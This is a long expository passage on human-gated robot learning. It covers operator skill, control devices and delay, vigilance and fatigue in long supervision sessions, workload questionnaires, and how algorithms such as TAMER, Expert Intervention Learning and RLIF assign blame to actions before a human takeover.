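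The single-person result alone does not show that conflict is to blame, because a group usually includes some less skilled people and a single demonstrator may be better than the group average. The nut example is stronger evidence because compatibility there depends on the policy already in place. A demonstration counts as incompatible if it differs from what the policy has learned, however good it is, so a different starting policy could reverse how the two demonstrators are judged.

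Correcting a robot raises the same problem, since each correction adds to what the policy has already learned. If several operators take turns on one robot, the second may spend part of their shift overriding a grasp that the first taught it. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using the same operator for every method they compared on a task. This makes the comparison of algorithms fair, but it doesn't test what happens when operators change.

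Practice reduces some of the differences between operators. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by a team at the robot maker AgiBot, draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection. In its logs, six operators who worked continuously in front of a flat screen completed between about 180 and 400 successful items per hour of effective work at the start, and between 790 and 1,030 after five to seven weeks. The fastest operator was a little over twice as fast as the slowest at first, and about 1.3 times as fast at the end. Novices moved one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements.

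These logs count output, so they can't show whether the operators' methods became more alike as well as faster. They also come from people who do the job every week, while research studies often use operators with far less practice. In the handover task of Narayanan and colleagues, two novices who received no feedback averaged 45.4 and 71.8 seconds per attempt over 30 attempts. The standard errors imply that the slower novice's times also varied about three times as much. This comparison illustrates the range among novices, but two people are too few to measure it.

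### What the controls allow

How skilled an operator appears can depend on the device they use. *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of moving a robot arm by having ten people do five tasks with the same arm and many-jointed robot hand. In the DexDirect system, the operator drags the arm by a handle on its wrist. TeleDex tracks a smartphone that the operator moves, and AnyTeleop tracks the operator's arm with a camera. Finger control was the same in all three conditions.

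| Task | Handle on the robot | Tracked phone | Camera tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a Jenga tower | 94% | 69% | 44% |
| Unplugging a USB connector | 95% | 81% | 39% |
| Turning a tray, then moving a cube | 96% | 85% | 50% |
| Wiping a word off a whiteboard | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| Typing three letters on a keyboard | 71% | 32% | 0% |

Within the same time limits, the participants collected 481 successful demonstrations with the handle, 151 with the phone and 28 with the camera. Video of the failures with camera tracking shows that, at the whiteboard, people couldn't control how far the hand was from the surface, so the eraser pressed unsteadily or too lightly. At the keyboard, the robot responded late, so a quick tap became a long press that typed the same letter several times.

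The size of the gap is uncertain. Kim and colleagues designed the handle system and rebuilt the camera system on their own robot, and participants had one minute to practise each task. More practice might have narrowed the differences. The handle also has several advantages, including no tracking delay and a direct feel for contact, and the study does not separate their effects.

Guiding the robot by hand gives better actions but can give worse images to learn from. The operator's hands can block the camera's view of the point of contact, so some earlier systems had to replay each movement afterwards to get clean images. The operator also has to stand next to the robot, and the participants rated the work as more physically demanding.

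Delay affects any remote correction. The operator moves the knob, the command travels to the robot, software smooths it, the robot moves, and the image returns to the screen. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* writes the total as

T_total = T_command + T_processing + (the slowest body part needed) + T_video

If the gripper is slower than the arm, speeding up the arm hardly helps. A smoothing filter may take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute yet delay the motion by more than 200 milliseconds, because it holds back sudden changes. A team therefore has to measure the time between command and motion, because computing time is a poor guide to it.

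The AgiBot team tested the effect of added delay in simulation by having operators steer a gripper to a target. For a 2 cm target, the average time over ten trials per condition was about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds. Operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then reversed. On a scoring system like that of Teegavarapu and colleagues, this would look like poor judgement, although the operators were reacting sensibly to an old image. Below about 100 milliseconds, people hardly noticed the lag, and reducing it further made little difference.

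The design of the controls also affected trained people's results. Picking an item up from the floor and putting it on a table took a median of 35.7 seconds when a hand controller had to drive the robot's base, waist, head and arms in turn, and 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software handled the waist. In another test, an experienced operator opened doors in 83% of attempts when the robot followed its commanded position rigidly, and in all attempts when it could give way on contact. Peak force on a representative attempt fell from 120.5 to 34.6 newtons. A person correcting a jammed module with a stiff arm faces the same difficulty, because a hand movement that is a few millimetres off makes the arm push hard against the module.

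Results from the AgiBot team suggest that a robot can learn the awkward movements that a control device introduces into demonstrations, even though the robot will never use the device. The team trained policies on demonstrations with increasing shares of pauses and detours, and the policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance and about 45% of the jerkiness. These results came from single training runs on one task.

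The team also measured what happens when the operator can see more than the policy. A block lay outside the robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer arm. An operator standing in the room could see the block and immediately reached with the correct arm. A policy trained on those demonstrations chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because nothing in its camera images explained the choice. Accuracy was still only 53% when the operator was restricted to the robot's view but already knew where the block was. When the operator made the robot lean over and look before reaching, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials.

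Leaning over to look at a block adds steps, and an operator who can already see the block doesn't need to do it. An efficiency score would penalize this movement, and a rule that removes detours would delete it from the data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends keeping movements that gather information and removing those that only compensate for poor equipment. Telling the two apart in a recording requires knowing what the operator could see at the time.

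## Fatigue, workload and failing attention in long sessions

The AgiBot logs show operators getting faster over weeks of practice, but an operator may still get worse within a single session. During training, operators watch the robot arm for failures and steer it out of them, and these two jobs tire people in different ways.

Sessions can easily last long enough for operators' attention to decline. In Zhang and colleagues' real-robot experiments, their method took 35 to 60 minutes to pass a 90% success rate. In laboratory monitoring tests, attention often declines sooner than that.

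### The decline in detection

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts that Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of this problem during the Second World War, when he observed that radar operators detected targets less accurately after long periods of watching. In his best-known laboratory test, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally made a double step, and they missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

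The size of the decline varies with the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in target detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that researchers have also found the decline outside the laboratory, in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security-camera monitoring and airport baggage screening. People tend to miss more events and respond more slowly.

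A falling detection rate can mean that people see less well or that they have become more reluctant to respond. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two by also counting false alarms. If H is the share of real events a person reports and F is the share of non-events they report by mistake, their sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. Suppose a person starts by catching 85% of events with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.68. Later they catch only 75%. If their false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.32 and they have become worse at telling events from non-events. If their false alarms have dropped to 2%, d′ is 2.73, and they can tell the difference as well as before but want more evidence before they respond.

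In robot training, a miss is a failure the operator doesn't catch, and a false alarm is a premature takeover. Premature takeovers are hard to count because nobody knows whether the robot would have recovered without the takeover. If a training log shows fewer takeovers towards the end of a session, it is therefore impossible to tell from the log which kind of change took place, or whether the robot improved.

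### Why attention declines

The most common explanation is that sustained attention uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them. Its supporters point out that harder tasks produce steeper declines, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* adds that lack of sleep seems to make the effect worse. The kind of difficulty also matters. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people had to hold spatial information in mind. Robot operators do this whenever they compare the arm's path with the one they expected.

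Underload theories hold that monitoring is too dull to keep the mind occupied, so thoughts drift to other things. Early versions attributed the decline in attention to falling arousal. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, these versions had trouble explaining why people consistently find monitoring tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, but later theories based on mind-wandering overcome this problem.

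A third account, resource-control theory, combines parts of both. It assumes that total attention stays about the same but people gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to mind-wandering. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this theory and found that vigilance and executive control decline together.

The simplest version of the resource theory does not easily explain the effects of motivation. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that people's attention declined less when they expected a reward. People also often recover towards the end of a task if they know it is nearly over. Neither should happen if the supply of attention is exhausted. Supporters of the theory can reply that people hold some effort in reserve and use it when they are more motivated. This is plausible, but it makes the theory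 harder to test, because the theory can then explain almost any recovery.

The theories differ on when attention is most likely to fail during robot training. If hard work depletes attention, the risk should build up during the early period of constant takeovers, whereas boredom should cause more trouble later, when the robot succeeds almost every time. Both could happen in the same session.

### Drivers who watch a car drive itself

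Supervising a robot is more like monitoring an automated car than watching a clock face, because the driver also has to notice when a capable machine is about to make a mistake. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated self-driving car. Their detection rate fell steeply over the drive and their reactions slowed. They also found the monitoring demanding and distressing, although the car did all the driving.

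A later study led by the psychologist Eric Greenlee again used a 40-minute simulation, and accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent, according to New Atlas. His co-author Patricia DeLucia attributed the decline to complacency, meaning that people get used to the car driving well and stop checking. In a Rice University account (2019), she also linked it to the general finding that people are poor at monitoring for rare hazards. These explanations differ, because a complacent driver could still see the hazard but has stopped looking for it, whereas a driver with depleted attention may look straight at it and fail to react.

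Long drives tire people in ordinary cars too, so the comparison with manual driving is important. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that vigilance declines more when the driving is automated. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had participants drive four partially automated cars on real roads while doing a detection task. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises the results: vigilance declined more with the automation on than in manual driving, and the decline differed considerably between cars. The differences between cars suggest that the design of the system affects how quickly attention declines. This probably applies to robot interfaces as well,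 though the size of the effect can't be inferred from cars.

Cabrall and colleagues (2016) caution against applying the laboratory findings too directly even to driving. They reviewed the published experiments and found little overlap between the tasks that established the vigilance decrement and those that driving researchers use. In Mackworth's test, a double step lasted only a moment, while a car's drift out of its lane stays visible and gets worse.

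A robot arm is more like the car in this respect. A jammed memory module stays jammed until the attempt ends, so an operator whose mind has wandered for five seconds can still catch it. Inattention would then show up mainly as longer takeover delays. But a crooked grip may be visible for only a second before the gripper closes and the grip looks normal, so an operator who isn't paying attention at that moment could miss the error altogether.

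### Supervising several uncrewed aircraft

Studies of uncrewed aircraft cover longer sessions. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, asked 131 students to supervise four simulated aircraft for two hours. Software chose the routes, and the students checked its analysis of the images the aircraft sent back. In the easier of the two main tasks, they confirmed how many green diamonds appeared among other symbols. In the harder task, they checked whether the software had marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, which differed slightly in shape from friendly tanks. They had 20 seconds to check each tank image before it disappeared. The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

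Performance on the easier task mostly held up in the second hour. On the harder task, accuracy in the group with unreliable software was fairly stable for 45 minutes, then fell for about an hour. Between minutes 90 and 105, it was well below its starting level, with an effect size of 1.99 (psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large). It recovered completely in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students could see on the map that the aircraft had nearly finished their routes. Accuracy in the group with reliable software also declined, but less and for a shorter time.

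Each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so some of the change between periods may reflect which images fell in each one. The more general pattern is harder to explain that way, because students in both groups also left more images unprocessed after about 45 minutes.

In a study by Wohleber and colleagues, tired students accepted the software's recommendations on the tank task less and less often, even in the group for which it was usually right. The researchers had expected them to rely on it more. They suggest that checking the software's advice had become one more task, and that tired people drop tasks. Similarly, some tired robot operators may find it easier to take over and finish the job themselves than to keep judging whether the robot is performing well.

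In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised a simulated group of vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half of the time. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, they checked their phones, read books and got up for snacks while the researchers recorded them on video. They also made extra work for themselves, keeping busy 11% of the time although the simulation needed them only 5% of the time.

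The best performer paid the most attention. But the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, because he returned his attention to the screen at regular intervals. Most of the other top performers were also distracted for about a third of the time. These results are weak evidence for MIT News's claim that some distraction improves performance, because nobody assigned participants to be distracted, and a few high scorers show only that distracted people can score well. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a thesis from the same laboratory that may draw on the same sessions, found that people who directed more attention to the task performed better. Directed attention also fell from hour to hour, although the low workload did not necessarily lower performance.

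Looking away may also be safer in that simulation than beside a robot. The simulation generated an event for the person to respond to when a vehicle needed attention. A human-gated robot doesn't do this, so an operator who is reading when the arm grips the module crookedly gets no alert.

Some watchers may cope better than others, but they are hard to identify in advance. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the four-hour study. In Wohleber and colleagues' much larger sample, none of five standard personality traits predicted accuracy, but students who reported more distress left more images unprocessed.

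### When failures become rare

Automation researchers often claim that more reliable systems are harder to monitor, and Hart repeats the claim in her introduction. One reason is that there is less to see. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a low rate of critical events, dull tasks and hard-to-use displays among the conditions researchers have linked to the vigilance decrement.

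If each attempt with the memory module takes 30 seconds, the operator watches 120 attempts an hour. A policy that fails half the time fails once a minute on average, while one that fails in 2% of attempts fails once every 25 minutes. At the lower rate, the operator watches dozens of successes for every failure and sees only two or three failures an hour. With so few failures, it is also almost impossible to measure how well the operator is doing, because a miss rate of 50% could come from missing just one failure out of two.

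Rare failures would delay takeovers even if attention were perfect. By the standard reasoning of signal detection theory, a person who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should step in when

P(what they see | failure) / P(what they see | no failure) > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_early / C_miss)

Here p is the chance that an attempt is failing, and C_early and C_miss measure how bad a needless takeover and a missed failure are. If the two are equally bad and half of all attempts fail, any evidence that favours failure justifies a takeover. If only 2% fail, the evidence has to favour failure by 49 to 1. A slight tilt of the module is therefore enough reason to take over in the first case, but in the second the operator should probably wait. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a needless takeover, the required ratio is 0.1 to 1 when half the attempts fail and still 4.9 to 1 when 2% fail.

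This gives a second reason for the rising tolerance that *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* built into its experiments. An operator who waits longer to correct a better robot may be reasoning sensibly from experience, but this looks the same to an observer as lapsing attention. The distinction matters because rest may restore attention but won't change the operator's correct belief that the robot rarely fails.

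In the aircraft study, the decline was steeper with the less reliable software. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about reliability, because the study didn't really test rare failures. With 60 images of each kind, the better software would have made about 8 mistakes and the worse about 24, and the students had to respond to every image. The unreliable software mainly made the work harder, and the students rated their workload higher. Supervision may therefore be difficult both early in training, when frequent errors wear the operator down, and late in training, when long quiet stretches let their mind wander. No experiment here follows one operator throughout training.

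Being able to act on what they see may help operators stay attentive. Wohleber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who spotted a threat to an aircraft could destroy it with the mouse. They showed no vigilance decrement, whereas a similar task that involved only detecting warnings had produced one within about half an hour. Takeovers give a robot operator the same kind of involvement, at least while they are frequent enough to keep the operator busy.

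### The physical strain of steering

According to Wohleber and colleagues, simulator studies also suggest that long periods of passive watching leave drivers less alert after they take back manual control. If so, a robot operator's correction may be worse after 25 quiet minutes than after one. The operator has to go from doing almost nothing to making precise movements within a few seconds.

Steering a robot also tires the body, and how much depends heavily on the device. In the ALOHA system, the operator moves two small robot arms by hand, and two larger arms copy the motion. Aldaco, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) redesigned it in *ALOHA 2* for a group of robots that can collect thousands of demonstrations a day. Opening the original handheld gripper took 14.68 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift a 1.5 kg weight, while opening the new one takes 0.84 newtons. An operator who records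 300 demonstrations in a day and opens the gripper four times in each would open it 1,200 times, using small hand muscles that people rarely train.

The weight of the small arms also strains the operator's shoulders. Aldaco and colleagues compared two ways of supporting it. Six people fitted shapes into holes for 10 minutes with each, completing 1.38 shapes per minute when adjustable hanging retractors carried the weight and 0.97 when motors in the arms did. Some participants said the motorised version needed more force and made their movements choppier. So a device that is tiring to hold can also lower the quality of the actions the robot learns from. With only six people and short sessions, the test can't show how the gap changes over a working day.

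The researchers report the force on the gripper and say that the new design significantly reduces hand fatigue, but they did not publish a measurement of fatigue. Their advice to pause at least every 10 minutes comes from observing operators. It shows how long people who run such a fleet think operators can safely work without a break, and 10 minutes is far shorter than the training sessions described above.

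Correcting a robot should be easier on the hands than recording demonstrations, because a person supervising a policy might move for only a few seconds in every minute, while a person recording demonstrations moves almost constantly. But if the control device is a pair of small arms, the operator may have to hold them up the whole time in order to take over quickly, and then the shoulders get little rest even when the robot is doing well. A SpaceMouse avoids this because it sits on the desk, but its control is less natural.

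### What the NASA-TLX records

Most studies of teleoperation measure operator workload with the NASA-TLX. After the task, participants rate six things, usually from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Some researchers weight the ratings by importance. Others, including Wohleber and colleagues, take a plain average, which is easy to compute but can hide differences between the six ratings.

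Kim and colleagues compared control devices using an adapted version of the questionnaire in which a lower score means less workload.

| Rating | Handle on the robot | Tracked phone |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 1.77 | 3.19 |
| Frustration | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| Effort | 2.17 | 3.40 |
| Physical demand | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Average of all six ratings | 2.01 | 3.08 |

The handle is clearly easier to use according to the average score. But physical demand makes up only a sixth of that score, so an increase of 0.51 raises the average by less than 0.09, while the fall in mental demand alone lowers it by 0.24. This is a reasonable way to score a few minutes of work, but physical strain can build up over hours. Each participant spent 11 minutes of timed work with each device, spread over five tasks, and a device that people prefer after 11 minutes may hurt after four hours. Kim and colleagues call for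 longer studies.

A low workload score also doesn't mean that the operator is still paying attention, because an alert person with an easy job and a bored one who has stopped looking can give the same score. In the two-hour aircraft study, the average workload was only about 36 out of 100. Yet accuracy on the harder task had dropped for much of the second hour, and on a separate questionnaire the students reported feeling much less engaged. Wohleber and colleagues call this passive fatigue, a state that comes from having too little to do. Workload questionnaires are better suited to detecting overload. Monitoring doesn't always produce low scores, though, and the drivers in the 2018 experiment reported a high workload from it.

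Participants usually fill in the questionnaire once, at the end, so their answers cover the whole session and may depend most on how the last few minutes felt. If an operator struggles through 20 minutes of constant takeovers and then watches the robot succeed for 40, a single rating of "moderate" describes neither period. Repeating the questionnaire every 15 minutes would show the change, but each repetition would interrupt the monotony that the researchers want to study.

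### What robot-learning studies have measured

Robot-learning researchers often mention fatigue. Zhang and colleagues blame it for some of the inconsistency in takeover timing, but their video test did not compare people's earlier marks with their later ones. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, limit how often a simulated robot asks for help because people tire. But the helper in their experiments is a program whose advice does not get worse with use, and every request carries the same small penalty. Their results show that a robot can learn with fewer requests, but the benefit to a tired person is an assumption.

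Aldaco and colleagues' software stores the operator's username and the time with every session. Analysts could use these records to see whether a person's movements become slower, jerkier or less successful as the day goes on, but Aldaco and colleagues report using them only to filter out faulty data. Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings of supervised training could be used to study takeovers in a similar way, if someone marked when each error began.

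None of this work measures how takeover delays, missed failures or the quality of corrections change with time on task, so conclusions about long robot-training sessions rest on evidence from other fields. Radar, driving and aircraft studies suggest that people miss more rare events the longer they watch, and this probably applies to robot operators too. The timing is much less certain. Laboratory declines mostly appear within 20 to 30 minutes, but the students who supervised aircraft kept up their performance for 45. Robot operators often have to put the parts back between attempts, and these short breaks may delay the decline further.

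The claim that tired operators make worse corrections has the least support. The vigilance studies measure whether people notice things but seldom how well they move afterwards, and the hardware report measures movement but does not follow people for long. It is reasonable to expect sore hands and wandering attention to make corrections clumsier, but any figure for how much would be a guess.

### How practice can hide fatigue

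Even a study that recorded every takeover could miss the effect of fatigue, because operators also learn during a session how the robot tends to fail, where to look and how the device responds. The gains from learning can be large. Drivers, for example, were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

Suppose an operator's takeover delay starts at 2.0 seconds. Over an hour, practice shortens it by 0.6 seconds and fatigue lengthens it by 0.5. The delay ends at 1.9 seconds, so a graph of the session would look almost flat even though the operator tired. Without fatigue, the delay would have fallen to 1.4 seconds.

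Average reaction times can also hide fatigue, which may show up as occasional long lapses while most responses stay quick. For example, an operator might take over 20 times early in a session with a delay of 2.2 seconds each time, then later make 18 takeovers with a delay of 1.5 seconds and two with a delay of 8 seconds. The average improves slightly, to 2.15 seconds, although two failures went unattended for long enough to break something. The four-hour study by Cummings and colleagues may contain a real case. They report that reaction times generally decreased over the session while people's ability to keep their attention on the task also decreased. Taken literally, this means people responded faster as they became more distracted, as one would expect if practice sped up the responses they were ready for.

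The robot changes during training too. Its easy failures disappear first, and those that remain may be harder to see, so the operator's delays can grow even without any loss of alertness. Some measures of the robot's progress also depend on the operator. On real robots, Zhang and colleagues count any attempt with a human intervention as a failure, which keeps the person's help from inflating the robot's score. But if a tired operator stops making needless takeovers, some attempts that would have counted as failures count as successes, and the policy appears to improve although only the operator has changed.

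A rest in the middle of the session would help separate practice from fatigue, because during a 15-minute break people keep most of what they have learned and should lose some of their tiredness. In the example above, a drop in delay from 1.9 seconds to 1.4 right after the break would reveal the hidden half second added by fatigue. The comparison works only if the robot's policy stays fixed across the break and the operator doesn't know when the session will end, since people who know the end is near may recover without any rest.

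Another test would be to bring in a second operator after 50 minutes and have both watch the same policy. If the newcomer catches failures that the first operator misses, the difference lies in the people, not the robot. The newcomer would need to have practised with that robot on an earlier day, or their inexperience could cancel out the advantage of being fresh.

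## What algorithms infer from the moments before a takeover

A learning algorithm has only the robot's actions, the moment of the takeover and the correction. It has no record of whether the operator was tired, was giving the robot a chance to recover or was looking at the wrong camera view. Its designers have to choose a rule for deciding, from this limited record, which of the robot's actions to blame.

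One version of the memory-module failure shows how the rules differ. Suppose the arm carries out ten actions a second. It grips the module crookedly, moves it over the slot and pushes it against the rim, and the operator takes over two seconds after the grip. The grip is then the 20th action before the takeover. The actions before the grip were fine, and the 19 after it were a reasonable attempt to seat a crookedly held module, so an ideal rule would assign blame only to the grip.

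### Spreading feedback over likely delays

The problem is older than learning from takeovers. Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and sends it positive or negative feedback. People respond a moment after the action they are judging, so TAMER divides each piece of feedback among several recent steps. If f is the probability density of the person's delay, a step that lasted from t₁ to t₂ seconds before the feedback gets the share

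∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

Each step's share of the feedback is the probability that the person was responding to that step. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a program that acts ten times a second divides the feedback equally among six steps, the third-last to the eighth-last. In the example takeover, this rule would give the grip none of the feedback.

According to a UT Austin project page, TAMER learns to predict the person's feedback and always chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. It ignores the action's later consequences, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The reason given in UT Austin lecture slides is that the trainer already has the long-term effects in mind. TAMER therefore relies entirely on the delay distribution to match feedback to the right step.

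A single distribution of delays suits a person who reacts quickly to something visible. Takeover delays are harder to describe this way because they depend on how slowly the error develops and how far the operator trusts the robot. A wider distribution would include the grip but give little information about it. If all delays up to four seconds were equally likely, each of the last 40 steps would get a fortieth of the blame.

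### Labelling a fixed window

Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, divides the record more sharply. It assumes that the operator regards some behaviour as good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays within those limits, and takes over as soon as it leaves them. The algorithm learns a cost C(s, a) for each action in each state and compares it with a threshold B. Training adds a loss of

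max(0, C − B) for each good-enough step, and max(0, B − C) for each bad step

One algorithm treats the robot's last steps before a takeover as bad and its earlier steps as good enough. During the correction, the operator's action should have a lower cost than any alternative. The algorithm can also treat the start of the correction as bad, since the operator may begin in a situation the robot should never have reached, but the researchers found this unnecessary with a skilled operator.

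They tested the method on a small self-driving car and set the window to 15 steps. The car planned its path 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and had usually been heading for trouble for about that long before reaching it. They judged the operator's reaction time to be much shorter, so it hardly affected their choice of window.

The labels made the car drive more smoothly. On a sharp right turn, a policy trained only on corrections, as in HG-DAgger, learned to avoid collisions after 223 steps of human driving, compared with 311 for Expert Intervention Learning. But the corrections-only policy weaved, because most of its training data showed a human swerving back from a wall. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. Expert Intervention Learning also trained on the stretches that the operator left alone, which gave it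 examples of smooth driving.

In the memory-module example, the crooked grip came 20 steps before the takeover. A 15-step window labels the last 15 actions as bad and the grip as good enough, so the algorithm learns to treat the mistake as acceptable. A 5-step window also misses the grip. A 30-step window includes it but also labels 29 other actions as bad, ten of which came before the grip and had nothing to do with the failure. Even a window of exactly 20 steps would label as bad 19 actions that didn't cause the problem.

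Wrong labels matter less when other attempts contradict them. If the arm makes the same approach in ten attempts and only one ends in a takeover, most of the labels for that approach will be correct. Early in training, though, nearly every attempt may end in a takeover, so labeling a wide window before each takeover will mark the approach as bad almost every time.

Liu and colleagues also use a 15-step window but treat it more mildly. They train by behaviour cloning and give each class of data, c, a weight

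w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P is the class's actual share of the data and P* the share the researchers want it to have. They set P* to one half for corrections and to zero for the pre-takeover window, and leave the share of full demonstrations unchanged. The robot's other steps make up the rest. Suppose the data are 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% pre-takeover steps and 65% other robot steps. Corrections then get a weight of 5, demonstrations 1, the window 0 and the other robot steps about 0.46.

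A weight of zero removes the steps from training without teaching the robot to avoid them. This also discards any good actions inside the window, but the loss is small because the robot produces plenty of data on its own. Mistakes outside the window are more harmful. The crooked grip, for example, would get a weight of 0.46, so the policy would learn to copy it.

When the researchers treated the pre-takeover steps like any other robot steps, success fell in both simulated tasks. This is good evidence that those steps were worse than average, but it doesn't show that every step was bad or that the window included the original mistakes.

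### One penalty that the critic carries back

RLIF (Luo et al.) gives a reward of −1 to the last action before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The critic propagates the penalty back to earlier steps, so RLIF doesn't need a window of steps before the takeover.

With a discount factor of 0.97, and if no second takeover follows, the last push against the rim has a return of −1. The grip happened 19 steps before that push, so its return is

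−0.97¹⁹ ≈ −0.56

The last action did not cause the failure, but it gets nearly twice the penalty of the action that did. A good action five steps before the grip gets −0.48, only a slightly smaller penalty than the grip gets.

The table shows how each rule would treat three of the robot's actions in this attempt, using a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for TAMER and the researchers' 15-step windows.

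| Rule | Sound action, 25 steps back | Crooked grip, 20 steps back | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | no blame | no blame | no blame |
| Expert Intervention Learning | good enough | good enough | bad |
| Weighted cloning (Liu and colleagues) | copied | copied | ignored |
| RLIF | −0.48 | −0.56 | −1 |

None of them singles out the grip, but only RLIF can correct its first estimate as it gathers more attempts, because its critic doesn't keep a fixed label for each step.

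The discount factor also affects the penalty for a mistake that takes time to show. If the operator notices the crooked grip only after six seconds, its penalty shrinks to −0.17. Late takeovers therefore make errors look less serious, and the policy is penalized less for errors that take longer to show. Luo and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments, which would give the grip a penalty of −0.83 after two seconds and −0.55 after six. A higher discount factor preserves more of the penalty, but it also passes more of it to the good actions before the mistake.

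### When bootstrapping finds the mistake

The −1 on the last push has little effect on what the arm learns, because a policy improves by comparing the actions available in the same state. Once the module is crooked and jammed, almost every small movement leads to a takeover and scores close to −1. At the moment of gripping, a straight grip leads to no takeover and scores 0, while a crooked one scores −0.56, so the arm learns to grip straight.

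The penalty on earlier actions also shrinks. If one grip in ten is crooked, the action just before the grip has a value of only about 0.97 × 0.1 × (−0.56), or −0.05, because it usually leads to success. That value rises towards zero as the arm learns to grip straight. With enough attempts, the penalty becomes concentrated at the point where good and bad attempts diverge.

The critic can compare crooked and straight grips only if the data contain both. If the arm always grips crookedly, the operator's straight grips can help, but only if the operator takes over early enough to demonstrate one.

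The critic also needs observations that distinguish a crooked grip from a straight one. Suppose the gripper hides the module's tilt from the camera once it closes. A crooked module and a straight one then look the same on the way to the slot, so the critic gives both the same value, an average of the two outcomes. Bootstrapping computes the value of each grip from the view that follows it, so the crooked grip gets the same value as the straight one. More training doesn't help, because the views between the grip and the slot don't show the tilt.

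Late takeovers can hide the cause in a similar way. If the arm swerves, corrects itself and is moving normally by the time the operator takes over, the penalty falls on a normal state that shows no sign of the earlier swerve. The critic lowers its estimate for normal movement and passes some of that reduction back to every action that leads there, including the good ones. Giving the critic a short history of observations would help with both problems, provided it reaches back to the mistake.

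### What the guarantee covers

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. They assume that the operator uses some reference behaviour as a yardstick for judging the robot, and that the yardstick may be better than the operator's own control. The shortfall is at most

min(V* − V_yardstick, V* − V_operator) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the value of the best policy, and the other two are the values of the yardstick and of the operator's control. The margin δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the operator objects, and ε is the larger of the rates at which the policy's choices differ from the operator's and from the yardstick's.

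The robot should end up nearly as good as the operator's judgement or manual control, whichever is better. The last term allows for errors too small to prompt a takeover, which can accumulate over an attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 0.02 and disagreement on half the steps, this term is 1 point on a scale where a perfect score is 100.

The corresponding limit for imitation depends only on how well the operator controls the robot, and the researchers conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, the standard method of imitating an expert's actions in states the robot visits. That conclusion is too strong in general, because both formulas are upper limits on the shortfall, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller actual shortfall. The paper does include a small example that reaches the limits, so they aren't needlessly loose.

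The proof allows for random mistakes by the operator. It assumes that the operator takes over with probability β when the robot's action is clearly worse and with probability 1 − β otherwise, where β is above one half. An algorithm would therefore still learn the right policy from an operator who gets 40% of these decisions wrong at random, though it would need more data. The proof doesn't cover late takeovers, because it assumes that the chance of a takeover depends only on the present state and the robot's action in it, and a late operator may be responding to something that happened 20 steps earlier.

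Luo and colleagues tested the idea with simulated operators of varying skill. These operators used a separate, better critic to decide when to step in. The table shows the weakest operator in each task. Scores are success rates for the pen task and percentages of a reference score for the two walking tasks.

| Task | Operator's own level | RLIF, takeovers for bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
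|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot can learn to do far better than the person who corrects it, provided the takeovers come at the right moments. In another test, the researchers made the critic worse at deciding when to intervene. For the weak walking operator, the final score fell from 103 with the best critic to 67 with a middling one and 34 with a poor one.

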